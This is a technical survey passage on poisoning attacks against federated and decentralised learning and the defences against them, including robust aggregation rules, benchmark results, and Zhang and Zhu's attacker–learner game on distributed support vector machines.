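Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove it robust, in 2026. They bound the smallest κ for which each rule is (f, κ)-robust, which is the worst-case ratio of the result's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. With 3 attackers among 30 clients, this ratio is between 1.08 and 6.56 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.62 for MultiKrum with m = 27. MultiKrum's bounds are never worse than Krum's, but the ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is better in the worst case.

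Krum's lower bound comes from a simple case in which 14 clients report 1 and 16 report 0, with three of the zeros coming from attackers. The honest mean is 14/27, or about 0.52. Krum must return a single client's report, which here is 0. MultiKrum averages the 16 zeros with 11 of the ones and gets 0.41. The attackers reported the same value as 13 honest clients, and most of Krum's error comes from using only one client's report.

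The median and the trimmed mean have a different weakness, which grows with the number of parameters. If an attacker can shift each of d parameters by a small amount e, the whole update moves by e√d. For a model with 262,144 parameters, about the size of the digit classifier that Lee and colleagues used, that is 512e. They propose a rule, RandEigen, whose error bound does not depend on d. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes updates at random, and is more likely to remove those far from the mean along that direction. It repeats this until the spread stops shrinking, then averages the rest.

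Lee and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most, where ε is the share of bad updates and may not exceed 1/12. The factor is 116 at ε = 1/12 and rises to about 900 when 1 percent of the updates are bad. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales with the size of the model, but it guarantees little about any particular system.

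The tests are more encouraging. Two earlier filters have theoretical guarantees similar to RandEigen's, but they are so slow that their practical versions filter each update in separate blocks of 1,000 parameters, which loses the guarantee. An attack designed to exploit this weakness cut the accuracy of both to about 10 percent on digit recognition, no better than plain averaging, while RandEigen kept 93.4 percent. RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with more than 30 for the others, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when nobody attacked.

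In all these federated tests the malicious clients sent corrupted updates, so the results measure how well the rule handles Byzantine nodes. Lee and colleagues justify the rule by observing that poisoned examples often produce much larger gradients than clean ones. Such a filter removes little of an attack whose gradients look ordinary, and they acknowledge that an attack might do harm while shifting each step only slightly.

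### Why the plain mean can win under label flipping

Peng and colleagues start by calculating how much a wrong label can change a gradient in softmax regression, a linear classifier that assigns a probability p_k to each of K classes. For an example with features a, the part of the gradient that belongs to class k is (p_k − 1)a if k is the example's label, and p_k·a otherwise. Changing the label from 3 to 6 adds a to the part for class 3 and subtracts a from the part for class 6. The whole gradient changes by √2‖a‖ whatever the current model is, and the attacker can't increase this without changing the features.

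Let δ be the share of poisoned clients, A the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients, and ξ the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and that mean. The mean of all the gradients equals the honest mean plus δ times the gap between the poisoned mean and the honest mean, so the attack can shift it by at most δA. In the example with seven clients, the two poisoned reports, −1 and 0, average −0.5, which is 4.7 below the honest mean. The error of the plain mean is therefore 2/7 of 4.7, or 1.34.

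The error of a robust rule depends on ξ instead. Peng and colleagues call a rule ρ-robust if its result's distance from the honest mean is always at most ρ times that of the farthest honest value. Like κ, ρ has a lower limit, which is the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. A rule that discards outliers also discards unusual honest clients, as MultiKrum did with the 5 and the 9, and this increases the error more when the honest clients differ more.

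Error here means the average squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, which is zero at a minimum. After long training, the remaining error is of order δ²A² with the plain mean and at most of order ρ²ξ² with a robust rule. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm whose output ignores the clients' identities can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

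If the clients hold similar data, ξ is small but A may not be, so the robust rule has the better guarantee. For clients whose data differ, Peng and colleagues show that with non-negative features, such as pixel values, A and ξ have the same kind of upper bound, 2√K times the length of the largest average feature vector at any client. When each honest client holds a class that no other honest client has, ξ reaches this order of magnitude, so A can't be much larger than ξ. The bounds then compare as follows, in multiples of ξ² and without constants.

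| Rule | Order of the error | 10 percent poisoned | 30 percent poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the mean, and centred clipping shortens updates far from the previous round's result. The entries for the robust rules are upper limits, so they allow for a larger error but don't prove that it occurs. The plain mean's entry matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Farhadkhani and colleagues that a trimmed mean is optimal, up to a constant factor, against poisoning, because they assume an attacker who can disturb the gradients without limit.

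### What happened in the label-flipping experiments

Peng and colleagues used ten clients and poisoned one by changing each of its labels b to 9 − b, so that a 3 became a 6. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small neural network on handwritten digits. LFighter, a defence built for label flipping, groups the clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups.

| Data across clients | Labels flipped at one client | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
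|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | none | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Similar | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Uneven | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| Uneven | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Very uneven | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Very uneven | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

With very uneven data, the plain mean is the most accurate, as the theory predicts. The attack lowers its accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean, but the trimmed mean has already lost 14 points before any labels are flipped. On this evidence, the advantage of the plain mean is mostly that it avoids the accuracy loss caused by the defence.

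The rows for uneven data show the opposite. When all of one client's labels are flipped, LFighter and FABA lose no accuracy, while the plain mean is 11 points behind them. The plain mean outperforms them under this full attack only when the data is extremely heterogeneous, but it needs less heterogeneity to do so when the attacker flips only some of the labels.

In a harsher test, each client held examples of only one digit. The honest clients therefore had no correct examples of the poisoned client's digit, and every rule fell well short of the accuracy reached without an attack. The plain mean still did best, and it generally stayed ahead when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned. It also did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when each client held a single class.

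Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean if the data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or if the disturbance from the attack is comparable to the heterogeneity. This advice is difficult to follow because a server that doesn't know which clients are poisoned can't measure A or ξ directly. A wrong guess about the attacker is also risky, since the plain mean offers no protection if a client starts sending false updates.

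The argument about gradients also applies to an SVM trained through a server. In the earlier example, the point (2, 0) with label −1 lay outside the band and had no effect on the line. Flipping its label gives it a hinge loss of 2.4 and a gradient of −(2, 0) for w. The stray point (1.5, 1.5) lay inside the band, and flipping its label reverses its gradient from −(1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 1.5). In general, a flip changes an example's gradient for w by ‖x‖ outside the band and by 2‖x‖ inside it, so a client that only flips labels has limited influence in any one round. An attacker who can also change the inputs does not face this limit unless the learner restricts their range.

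However, Peng and colleagues' theorems, like the stability bounds, assume a smooth loss and so do not cover the SVM. Peng and colleagues ran their experiments on softmax regression and neural networks, so these do not measure the damage to an SVM either.

### The weighted mean in a network without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to nodes that exchange models only with their neighbours. In each round, a node takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and theirs. The weights form a table with one row and one column per node, and each row and column adds up to 1.

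Because the columns add up to 1, every node's model has the same total weight across the network, so averaging between neighbours does not change the mean of all the models. Only the gradient steps move that mean, and they move it by the average of all the nodes' gradients, much as if a server had collected them. Poisoned nodes can again shift this average by about δA, and the error that remains after long training is of order δ²A² for any network shape.

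The result has several conditions:

- The network is connected, and the weights satisfy the row and column condition.
- The losses are smooth at the honest and the poisoned nodes, and both A and ξ are finite.
- Each node computes its gradient from all of its data in every round. The experiments with neural networks use random batches instead, which the theory does not cover.
- Poisoned nodes follow the procedure, including the averaging. A node that sends false models is outside the theorem.

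The shape of the network still affects how long training takes. A sparse network passes information slowly, and the terms in the bound that depend on its shape shrink only as the number of rounds grows.

Robust rules behave differently because each node applies the rule to its own neighbourhood, where poisoned nodes may be much more common than in the network as a whole. Let δ_max be the largest share of poisoned nodes in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. When the data are very heterogeneous, Peng and colleagues find an error of order δ_max²ξ² for the best robust rule in a broad class, compared with δ²ξ² for the weighted mean.

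In the network that Peng and colleagues call a fan, the honest nodes form a chain and the poisoned node is linked to all of them. With nine honest nodes, δ is 1/10, but δ_max is 1/3 because the neighbourhood of a node at the end of the chain contains only itself, one honest neighbour and the poisoned node. The squares of these shares differ by a factor of about 11. The guarantee for robust rules also requires the honest nodes to be well connected to each other, and none of the rules that Peng and colleagues examine meets this requirement on the fan. The problem is worse when the poisoned node is the only link between two groups of honest nodes. A robust rule that ignores the poisoned node cuts the groups off from each other, whereas the weighted mean keeps passing information through it.

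The experiments trained models on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using three networks of ten nodes with one poisoned node. When each node held its own classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule on the fan and on a simple line, and among the best on a denser network where δ_max was only 1/9. When the nodes held similar data, robust rules did better on the fan, and with mildly uneven data two of them did best on the denser network. Here too, which rule is most accurate depends on how much the data differ between nodes, and the network's shape affects the size of the gap.

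### How many clients an attacker controls in practice

In most of the tests above, 10 to 20 percent of the nodes were under attack. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that 20 percent of a system with a million phones is 200,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues raised the same objection to such high shares in 2022 in *Back to the Drawing Board*, which critically evaluates poisoning attacks on production systems. According to Peng and colleagues, that study found plain averaging robust in these systems when less than 0.1 percent of the clients were poisoned. This finding fits the bound for label flipping, where the error grows with the square of the poisoned share, so going from 10 percent to 0.1 percent shrinks it by a factor of 10,000.

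Shejwalkar and colleagues also argued that attacks which need compromised devices to coordinate are impractical, because coordination takes many resources and is easy to detect. Later research has weakened this argument somewhat. Attackers can run fake clients on virtual machines instead of breaking into real phones, although a server that verifies its clients may catch them. Mouri and colleagues show in simulations that compromised clients can defeat several robust rules without communicating. The attacker still has to infect the devices, and these clients send false updates. Mouri and colleagues write that attacks that only poison data have proved minimally effective at lowering a model's overall accuracy.

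When the clients are organisations, a single compromised one can make up a sizeable share of the total. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10 percent of the clients, the same share as in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Its data also differ from the other hospitals' data, and robust rules work worst when clients' data differ. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks on organisations unrealistic because an attacker would have to breach several well-guarded networks, but compromising one hospital requires breaching only one.

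All of these results come from simulations, not attacks on deployed systems. To show that an attacker could reach enough devices, Mouri and colleagues cite real malware that spread silently through phones and industrial equipment. That malware stole data or sabotaged machinery rather than poisoning federated training, and their example of an attack on a phone keyboard is hypothetical. The malware makes it plausible that an attacker could compromise enough devices, but it is not evidence of how much damage the poisoning would do.

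### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

The inventors of most defences tested them against a few attacks they picked themselves. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data, and with one or several local training passes per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Attackers held 4 of 20 clients in the runs with several local passes and up to 24 of 50 in the runs with one, so they were far stronger than the attackers in the production estimates.

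Eight of the attacks send false updates. The other seven use poisoned data, mostly to plant a backdoor. The benchmark measures the success of these seven as the share of targeted inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The table gives averages in percent.

| Rule | Digits: accuracy under false updates | Digits: accuracy under poisoned data | Digits: success of poisoned data | CIFAR-10: success of poisoned data |
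|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 89.6 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 90.1 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 89.0 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 88.4 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| MultiKrum | 57.2 | 92.7 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 94.2 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Without an attack, accuracy on digits averaged 95.1 percent. Poisoned data lowered it by only a few points under most rules, in line with Mouri and colleagues' remark. But under the plain mean, attackers got the answer they wanted on three out of four targeted digits. Krum and MultiKrum were much better at preventing this, but they did worse than the plain mean against false updates on digits, the threat they were designed for.

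Only two of the seven attacks under the heading "poisoned data" fit the definition of data poisoning used here: label flipping aimed at particular classes, and a simple backdoor. The other five also manipulate the training or enlarge the client's update before sending it. Averaged over all the defences, label flipping reduced accuracy on digits to 91.5 percent and succeeded on 26.6 percent of its targets. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by about one point and succeeded on 9.1 percent of its targets. The simple backdoor barely changed accuracy on either dataset and succeeded on 73 to 74 percent of its targets.

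Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers in a smaller test on digits, using three of the strongest attacks of each kind. As the share of malicious clients rose from 10 to 48 percent, accuracy under false updates fell by 15 to 35 percent, depending on the attack. Accuracy under the backdoor attacks hardly changed, but the success of those attacks rose by 4 to 37 percent.

Uneven data hurt nearly every defence. Under false updates on digits, with one local pass per round, accuracy with the median defence dropped from 91.9 percent on even data to 52.3 percent on uneven data. With FLTrust, it fell only from 95.4 to 88.3 percent. FLTrust computes an update from a small clean dataset at the server and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

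Mouri and colleagues object that this breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. A learner could collect a clean dataset separately, but it would have to resemble the clients' data. This is hardest to achieve when the clients differ widely, which is also when the other defences fail.

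## The game between attacker and learner on a distributed support vector machine

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the attacks in advance and ran each of them against each defence. A capable attacker would study the learner's method and fit the attack to it, and a learner who expects this can train differently. In papers published between 2015 and 2020, Zhang and Zhu modelled this contest as a game on a distributed support vector machine (DSVM) and used the game's equilibrium to predict the outcome.

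### Earlier games about spam filters

The first such games concerned classifiers on a single computer. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied spammers who learn to get past a filter once it is in use. Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, and labels the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer loses some utility for each feature changed and gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through.

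Suppose a message's total is 1.9 above the threshold. Deleting "free" lowers the total by 1.5 and the spammer's utility by 3, misspelling "pills" lowers them by 1.2 and 1, and adding "meeting" lowers them by 0.8 and 1. The disguise that sacrifices the least utility is to misspell "pills" and add "meeting", which lowers utility by 2, so the spammer does this only if getting through adds more than 2. Dalvi and colleagues compute this disguise for every message and then build a filter that accounts for it.

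Dalvi and colleagues mostly stop after one move by each side. They prove that an equilibrium exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they leave the general case open. Equilibria are usually too hard to compute, and Dalvi and colleagues thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays optimally. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton study a longer contest, in which the adversary adapts to the current classifier and the data miner then updates it. According to Zhang and Zhu, Kantarcioglu and colleagues used Stackelberg games to model this contest and showed that play can reach a steady state.

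In both games the adversary disguises inputs to an already trained classifier. Zhang and Zhu's attacker instead corrupts the training data, and the effect spreads through the links between nodes to parts of the network that the attacker did not attack directly.

### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker wants the trained DSVM to misclassify as many new inputs as possible. In *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, Zhang and Zhu (2017) assume that the attacker knows the training data at every node, the training algorithm and the links in the network. They justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. They add that a real attacker could collect this information by capturing nodes or by spreading a computer worm along the links.

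In earlier work on centralised classifiers, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. Full knowledge is still a reasonable starting point for analysing the worst case, because an attacker who knows less can't do better with the same budget.

The attacker is more limited. It controls a fixed set of nodes and can alter the features of the training examples there, up to a budget. This is data poisoning, not a Byzantine attack. The 2017 paper gives the example of several medical centres that jointly train a classifier to diagnose a disease. If an attacker alters the records at one centre, all the centres may start to give wrong diagnoses. Finding the altered records would require examining the data at every centre, which is expensive and sometimes impossible.

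The learner chooses the classifiers at all the nodes, subject to the consensus constraints. To compute its equilibrium strategy, it must also know which nodes the attacker controls and the attacker's budget and costs.

### The two objectives

Of the V nodes, V_l are honest and V_a are compromised. At a compromised node v, the attacker replaces each input x_vn with x_vn − δ_vn. Let h_vn(x) be the hinge loss of the classifier at node v on input x with label y_vn.

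The learner chooses every w_v and b_v to minimise

½ Σ_v ‖w_v‖² + V_l C_l Σ_(honest v) Σ_n h_vn(x_vn) + V_a C_l Σ_(compromised v) Σ_n h_vn(x_vn − δ_vn)

subject to the consensus constraints. The first term favours a wide margin. The second adds up the losses on the clean examples, and the third adds up the losses on the altered ones. If no node is compromised, V_l equals V and this is the ordinary DSVM objective. If one node out of six is compromised, losses at the honest nodes have a weight of 5C_l and losses at the compromised node a weight of only C_l. The 2017 paper gives every loss the same weight, V·C_l.

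The attacker chooses the changes δ_vn to maximise the same expression minus a cost,

C_a Σ_(compromised v) Σ_n ‖δ_vn‖₀,

subject to a budget at each compromised node,

Σ_n ‖δ_vn‖² ≤ C_δ.

The l0 norm ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries of δ. An attacker who changes three word counts in each of ten messages therefore incurs a penalty of 30C_a, however large the changes are. The budget C_δ limits the size of the changes, on the grounds that the learner would notice very large ones. With C_δ = 100, the attacker can move one example a distance of 10, or move 25 examples a distance of 2 each. Zhang and Zhu also allow a different budget at each node.

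The attacker's real goal is errors on new data. The model uses a proxy for this, the learner's training objective on the altered data.

### Why a zero-sum game has the same equilibria

The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's payoff includes a penalty for its changes, and the learner doesn't gain from that penalty. Zhang and Zhu show that a zero-sum game has the same equilibria. The earlier hub-and-leaf game can illustrate their argument.

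Suppose that breaking into the hub reduces the attacker's payoff by 1. The attacker then gets 5 from corrupting the hub if the defender inspects the leaf, and −1 if the defender inspects the hub. The defender's losses are still 6 and 0. If we also subtract 1 from the defender's losses whenever the attacker corrupts the hub, they become 5 and −1, and the game is zero-sum. This reduction is the same whichever node the defender inspects, so both players' best replies stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

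In this equilibrium the defender inspects the hub with probability ⅝, down from ¾, because the hub has become a less attractive target. The attacker still corrupts it with probability ¼. The value of the zero-sum game is 1.25, the attacker's average gain. The defender's actual average loss is 1.5, because it never receives the refund, which averages 0.25.

The same reasoning works for the DSVM. The attack cost depends on the changes δ_vn and not on the classifiers, so subtracting it from the learner's objective doesn't change which classifiers are best. The constraints are also separate, since the consensus constraints apply only to the learner and the budget applies only to the attacker. Both sides can therefore use a single function K, the learner's objective minus the attack cost. The learner minimises K and the attacker maximises it, and an equilibrium is a saddle point of K. As with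 the defender's refund, K at that point is lower than the learner's own objective by the attack cost.

### One vector in place of many

At a node with 40 examples, the attacker must choose 40 vectors, each inside its own hinge loss. Zhang and Zhu's Proposition 1 replaces them with one vector δ_v for the whole node. The proposition adapts a theorem about SVMs on a single computer from *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008).

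Take an example x with label y. After the attacker's change, the quantity inside its hinge loss is

1 − y(w·(x − δ) + b) = 1 − y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

If the loss is already above zero, the change adds y w·δ to it. If the example lies outside the band on the correct side, the part of the change needed to bring it to the edge of the band adds nothing to the loss.

In the four-point SVM example, the old line has w = (0.4, 0.8), with length 0.894, and misclassifies the stray point (1.5, 1.5). The points (1, 1) and (2, 3) lie on the edge of the band, and (2, 0) lies outside it. Suppose the attacker may move the points by a total distance of 1.

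| How the attacker uses the distance | Increase in total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| All on (1.5, 1.5) | 0.894 |
| Half on (1.5, 1.5), half on (1, 1) | 0.894 |
| Half on (1.5, 1.5), half on (2, 0) | 0.494 |
| All on (2, 0) | 0.494 |

No other division does better than 0.894, which is also the largest value of w·δ for any single vector δ of length 1. Xu and colleagues prove the general result by bounding the increase from both sides:

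1. The attacker can spend the whole budget on one misclassified example. Its loss is already positive, so the loss rises by the full y w·δ. The attacker may use δ or −δ, so the label makes no difference, and the increase can reach the maximum of w·δ.
2. If the attacker spreads the budget, an example that receives a share a of it can gain at most a times that maximum. The shares add up to 1, so the total gain can't exceed the maximum either.

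The first step requires that the data at each compromised node not be separable, meaning that every possible classifier gets at least one of the node's examples wrong. The theorem also requires a limit on total distance. The first version of the model used this limit (Zhang and Zhu, in *Secure and Resilient Distributed Machine Learning Under Adversarial Environments*). Later versions limit the sum of squared distances, which lets an attacker gain by spreading its changes.

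After this replacement, the learner minimises and the attacker maximises

½ Σ_v ‖w_v‖² + V·C_l Σ_v Σ_n h_vn(x_vn) + Σ_(compromised v) (V_a C_l w_v·δ_v − C_a‖δ_v‖₀)

with ‖δ_v‖² ≤ C_δ at each compromised node. (The losses at all nodes now have the weight V·C_l, a change from the earlier formula that Zhang and Zhu don't explain.) The hinge losses are those of the original, unaltered examples. The attack appears only in the last sum, and the two players' choices meet only in the product w_v·δ_v.

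This product is easy to interpret when the attacker faces no penalty for making changes, so that C_a = 0. The attacker then points δ_v in the same direction as w_v and makes it as long as the limit C_δ allows, which adds V_a C_l √C_δ ‖w_v‖ to the objective. A learner who expects this attack therefore trains an SVM with an extra penalty on the length of w. Xu and colleagues had similarly concluded that the usual penalty on ‖w‖ in an ordinary SVM already protects against the worst shift of the training data within some total distance. They also explain that limiting the total matters because, if each of m examples could move the full distance independently, the penalty could be up to m times as large and the learner would be far too cautious.

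### Charging for the size of a change

With ‖δ_v‖₀ as the cost measure, changing one feature costs C_a whether the change is 1 or 2, so the cost jumps from zero to C_a as soon as the feature changes at all. The theorem that Zhang and Zhu use to find a saddle point doesn't allow such jumps. They therefore replace the l0 norm with the l1 norm, ‖δ_v‖₁, which adds up the sizes of the changes, so that halving a change halves its cost.

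The attacker's problem at node v is then to maximise

V_a C_l w_v·δ_v − C_a‖δ_v‖₁ subject to ‖δ_v‖² ≤ C_δ.

Changing feature i by one unit in the harmful direction gives the attacker a gain of V_a C_l |w_i| at a cost of C_a. The attacker does not change a feature if the gain is no larger than the cost. It changes the other features in proportion to the difference between gain and cost, scaled up to use the whole budget.

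Suppose a spam filter counts how often each of three words occurs per hundred words of a message, and spam is labelled +1. The attacker has compromised two nodes. Let C_l = 1, C_a = 0.2 and C_δ = 4, so the length of δ_v can be at most 2.

| | "free" | "meeting" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w_i | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gain per unit, 2 × \|w_i\| | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gain minus cost, if positive | 0.6 | 0.8 | none |
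| Change δ_i | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |

The differences 0.6 and 0.8 form a vector of length 1, so the attacker doubles them to 1.2 and 1.6. The product term rises by 2 × (0.4 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 2.56 and the cost is 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, so the attacker's net gain is 2.

For example, a spam message with frequencies (2, 1, 3) scores −0.55 when the offset is b = −1, so the filter already misses it. The attacker subtracts δ_v to get (0.8, 2.6, 3), a message with less "free" and more "meeting" that is still labelled "spam" and scores −1.83. Training on this message pushes the filter towards treating "meeting" as a sign of spam.

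In this case the original cost would lead to almost the same attack, changing the same two words by 1.25 and −1.56. But the two costs can also give very different results. At C_a = 1.2, no word is worth changing under the l1 cost, however large the budget. Under the l0 cost, the attacker incurs the 1.2 once, uses the whole budget on "meeting" and gains 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The l0 cost matters less as the budget grows because it is fixed for each changed feature, while the l1 cost rises in proportion to the change.

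### The saddle point

With the l1 cost, the objective is convex in the learner's choices, so its value at a weighted average of two classifiers is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at each. It is also concave in the attacker's choices, so its value at a weighted average of two attacks is never lower than the same weighted average of its values at each. Each player's set of options is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and the budget keeps the attacker's set bounded.

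Under these conditions, a more general version of von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with a continuum of options, so the value is the same whether the learner minimises first or the attacker maximises first. Zhang and Zhu conclude that the simplified game has a saddle point and that neither player needs to randomise. This does not by itself prove that the original game has a saddle point, because its objective is not concave in the attacker's changes.

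The game can have more than one saddle point. If the gain from changing a feature exactly equals the cost of the change, the attacker gets the same payoff from a large change as from none, so several sizes of change may be consistent with equilibrium. The saddle points can differ only in the offset b and the attacker's changes. They all share the same weight vector w, because the term ½‖w‖² makes the learner's best w unique.

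The three-node chain A–B–C from the introduction to ADMM can be solved directly. Each node holds one example, and without an attack the nodes agree on w = 1. Suppose the attacker compromises A, with C_δ = 9 and C_a = 0.1, so that the change δ can range from −3 to 3. Below w = 1, the slope of the learner's objective is 3w − 5.1 + δ, which is zero at w = 0.7 when δ = 3. At that point, each unit of δ gains the attacker 0.7 and incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker has no reason to reduce δ, and the pair w = 0.7, δ = 3 is a saddle point.

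A weaker attacker, with δ up to 2.1, doesn't change the learner's best choice of w = 1, because the minimum stays at the sharp bend in A's hinge loss. Even at w = 0.7 every prediction stays the same, because the classifier has one weight and no offset, so only the sign of w matters. With several features, the attack can also change the direction of w, and so change the predictions.

### The algorithm at each node

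Zhang and Zhu look for the saddle point by letting the two players take turns. They use the ADMM round for an ordinary DSVM and add one step for the attacker. In each round, the following happens at every node v:

1. If v is compromised, the attacker takes the current w_v and solves the problem above for δ_v. At an honest node δ_v is zero.
2. The learner solves the quadratic program for λ_v.
3. The learner computes the classifier r_v = U_v⁻¹(X_vᵀ Y_v λ_v − f_v) and sends it to the neighbours.
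4. The learner updates the multiplier α_v.

The only difference in the learner's steps is an extra term in the vector f_v, which is now

f_v = V_a C_l δ_v + 2α_v − η Σ_u (r_v + r_u),

with a zero added to the end of δ_v for the offset. The matrix X_v still contains the original examples. In the spam filter, suppose the node has two neighbours and η = 1. The entries of U_v for the weights are then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If λ_v didn't react, the attack would shift the weights by −2δ_v/5, or (−0.48, 0.64, 0), which is enough to reverse the signs of the first two.

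The next table follows the algorithm on the chain A–B–C, with the same settings as before and η = ½.

| Round | δ at A | w at A | w at B | w at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Final | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In round 1 the attacker does nothing, because all the weights start at zero and changing the data would gain it nothing. In round 2 it sees w = 1 at node A and uses its whole budget, which lowers A's weight to 0.25. Node B first reacts in round 3, after receiving the new value from A. Nodes B and C have clean data and never receive δ, but the consensus constraints bring their weights to 0.7 as well.

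For a fixed attack, Zhang and Zhu prove that the learner's steps converge to the best reply. They show that a weighted sum of the squared distances from the multipliers and the midpoints between neighbours to their final values falls each round. The full algorithm, in which the attack also changes, isn't guaranteed to converge to the saddle point, although they conclude that it does. In the chain with C_a = 0.8, for example, the saddle point is w = 0.8 and δ = 2.7, but the attacker's step returns only 0 or 3 unless A's weight is exactly 0.8.

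Most of the computation in a round goes into solving the quadratic program, and it grows with the cube of the number of examples at the node. The attacker or the learner can change plans during training without restarting it. For example, the attacker can pause or move to another node, and the learner can add nodes, links or examples.

### One small game at each node

The attacker's step at node v uses only w_v, so an attacker who controls several nodes can solve a separate problem at each. The learner's steps at v use only the local data, the local attack and the neighbours' classifiers. Zhang and Zhu therefore call this a "Game of Games". At each node, a local learner plays against a local attacker, and the messages between neighbours connect these games. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Zhu count one game for each compromised node, because the learner at an honest node has no opponent.

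This view lets us trace an attack through the network one link at a time. In the chain, the game at A produces a low weight, B receives it as an ordinary message, and B's next message passes part of the effect to C. The view also suggests that a compromised node can recover because neighbours with clean data pull its classifier back, though this pull is weak if most of its neighbours are compromised too.

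In the small games, the set of compromised nodes is fixed. In the 2017 paper, Zhang and Zhu add an earlier stage in which the attacker chooses that set. The attacker has a budget to divide among the nodes, and attacking node v uses a fixed amount h_v of it. Taking over more nodes leaves less budget for each one, so the attacker must choose between a few strong attacks and many weak ones. For each possible plan, it has to predict the equilibrium of the game that follows. With only six nodes, there are already 63 possible sets of targets, and many ways to divide the budget within each set.

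### Flipping labels instead of changing features

An attacker who can edit labels but not inputs requires a different model. Zhang and Zhu introduced one in 2017 in *A game-theoretic analysis of label flipping attacks on distributed support vector machines*, and the 2020 paper presents it alongside the game on features.

Each node v lists its N_v examples twice, first with their true labels and then with the opposite labels, so its data matrix has 2N_v rows. An indicator θ_vn, which is 0 or 1, determines whether row n is used. The two indicators for each example must add up to 1, so exactly one of its labels is used. Honest nodes always use the true labels.

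The learner minimises and the attacker maximises

½ Σ_v ‖w_v‖² + V·C_l Σ_v Σ_n θ_vn × (hinge loss of row n) − V_a C_a × (number of flipped labels),

where n now runs over all 2N_v rows. Each flip also uses up some of the node's budget Q. The amounts can differ, for instance if some records are harder to edit. If every flip uses one unit, Q is simply the largest number of labels that the attacker can flip at that node.

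For a fixed classifier, the attacker compares each example's hinge loss under its original label with its hinge loss under the flipped label. Suppose a network has three nodes, and the only compromised one holds the four points from the SVM example. The current classifier is the old line, with C_l = 1 and C_a = 5. The net gain from a flip is then three times the increase in hinge loss, minus 5.

| Point and true label | Loss with true label | Loss with flipped label | Net gain from flipping |
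|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0), −1 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| (2, 3), +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5), +1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −7.4 |

With Q = 1, the attacker flips (2, 0), the point the classifier gets right by the widest margin. With Q = 2, it also flips either (1, 1) or (2, 3). It never flips the stray point, even with Q = 4, because the flipped label would agree with the classifier and reduce the learner's loss. If C_a were above 7.2, the attacker would flip no labels.

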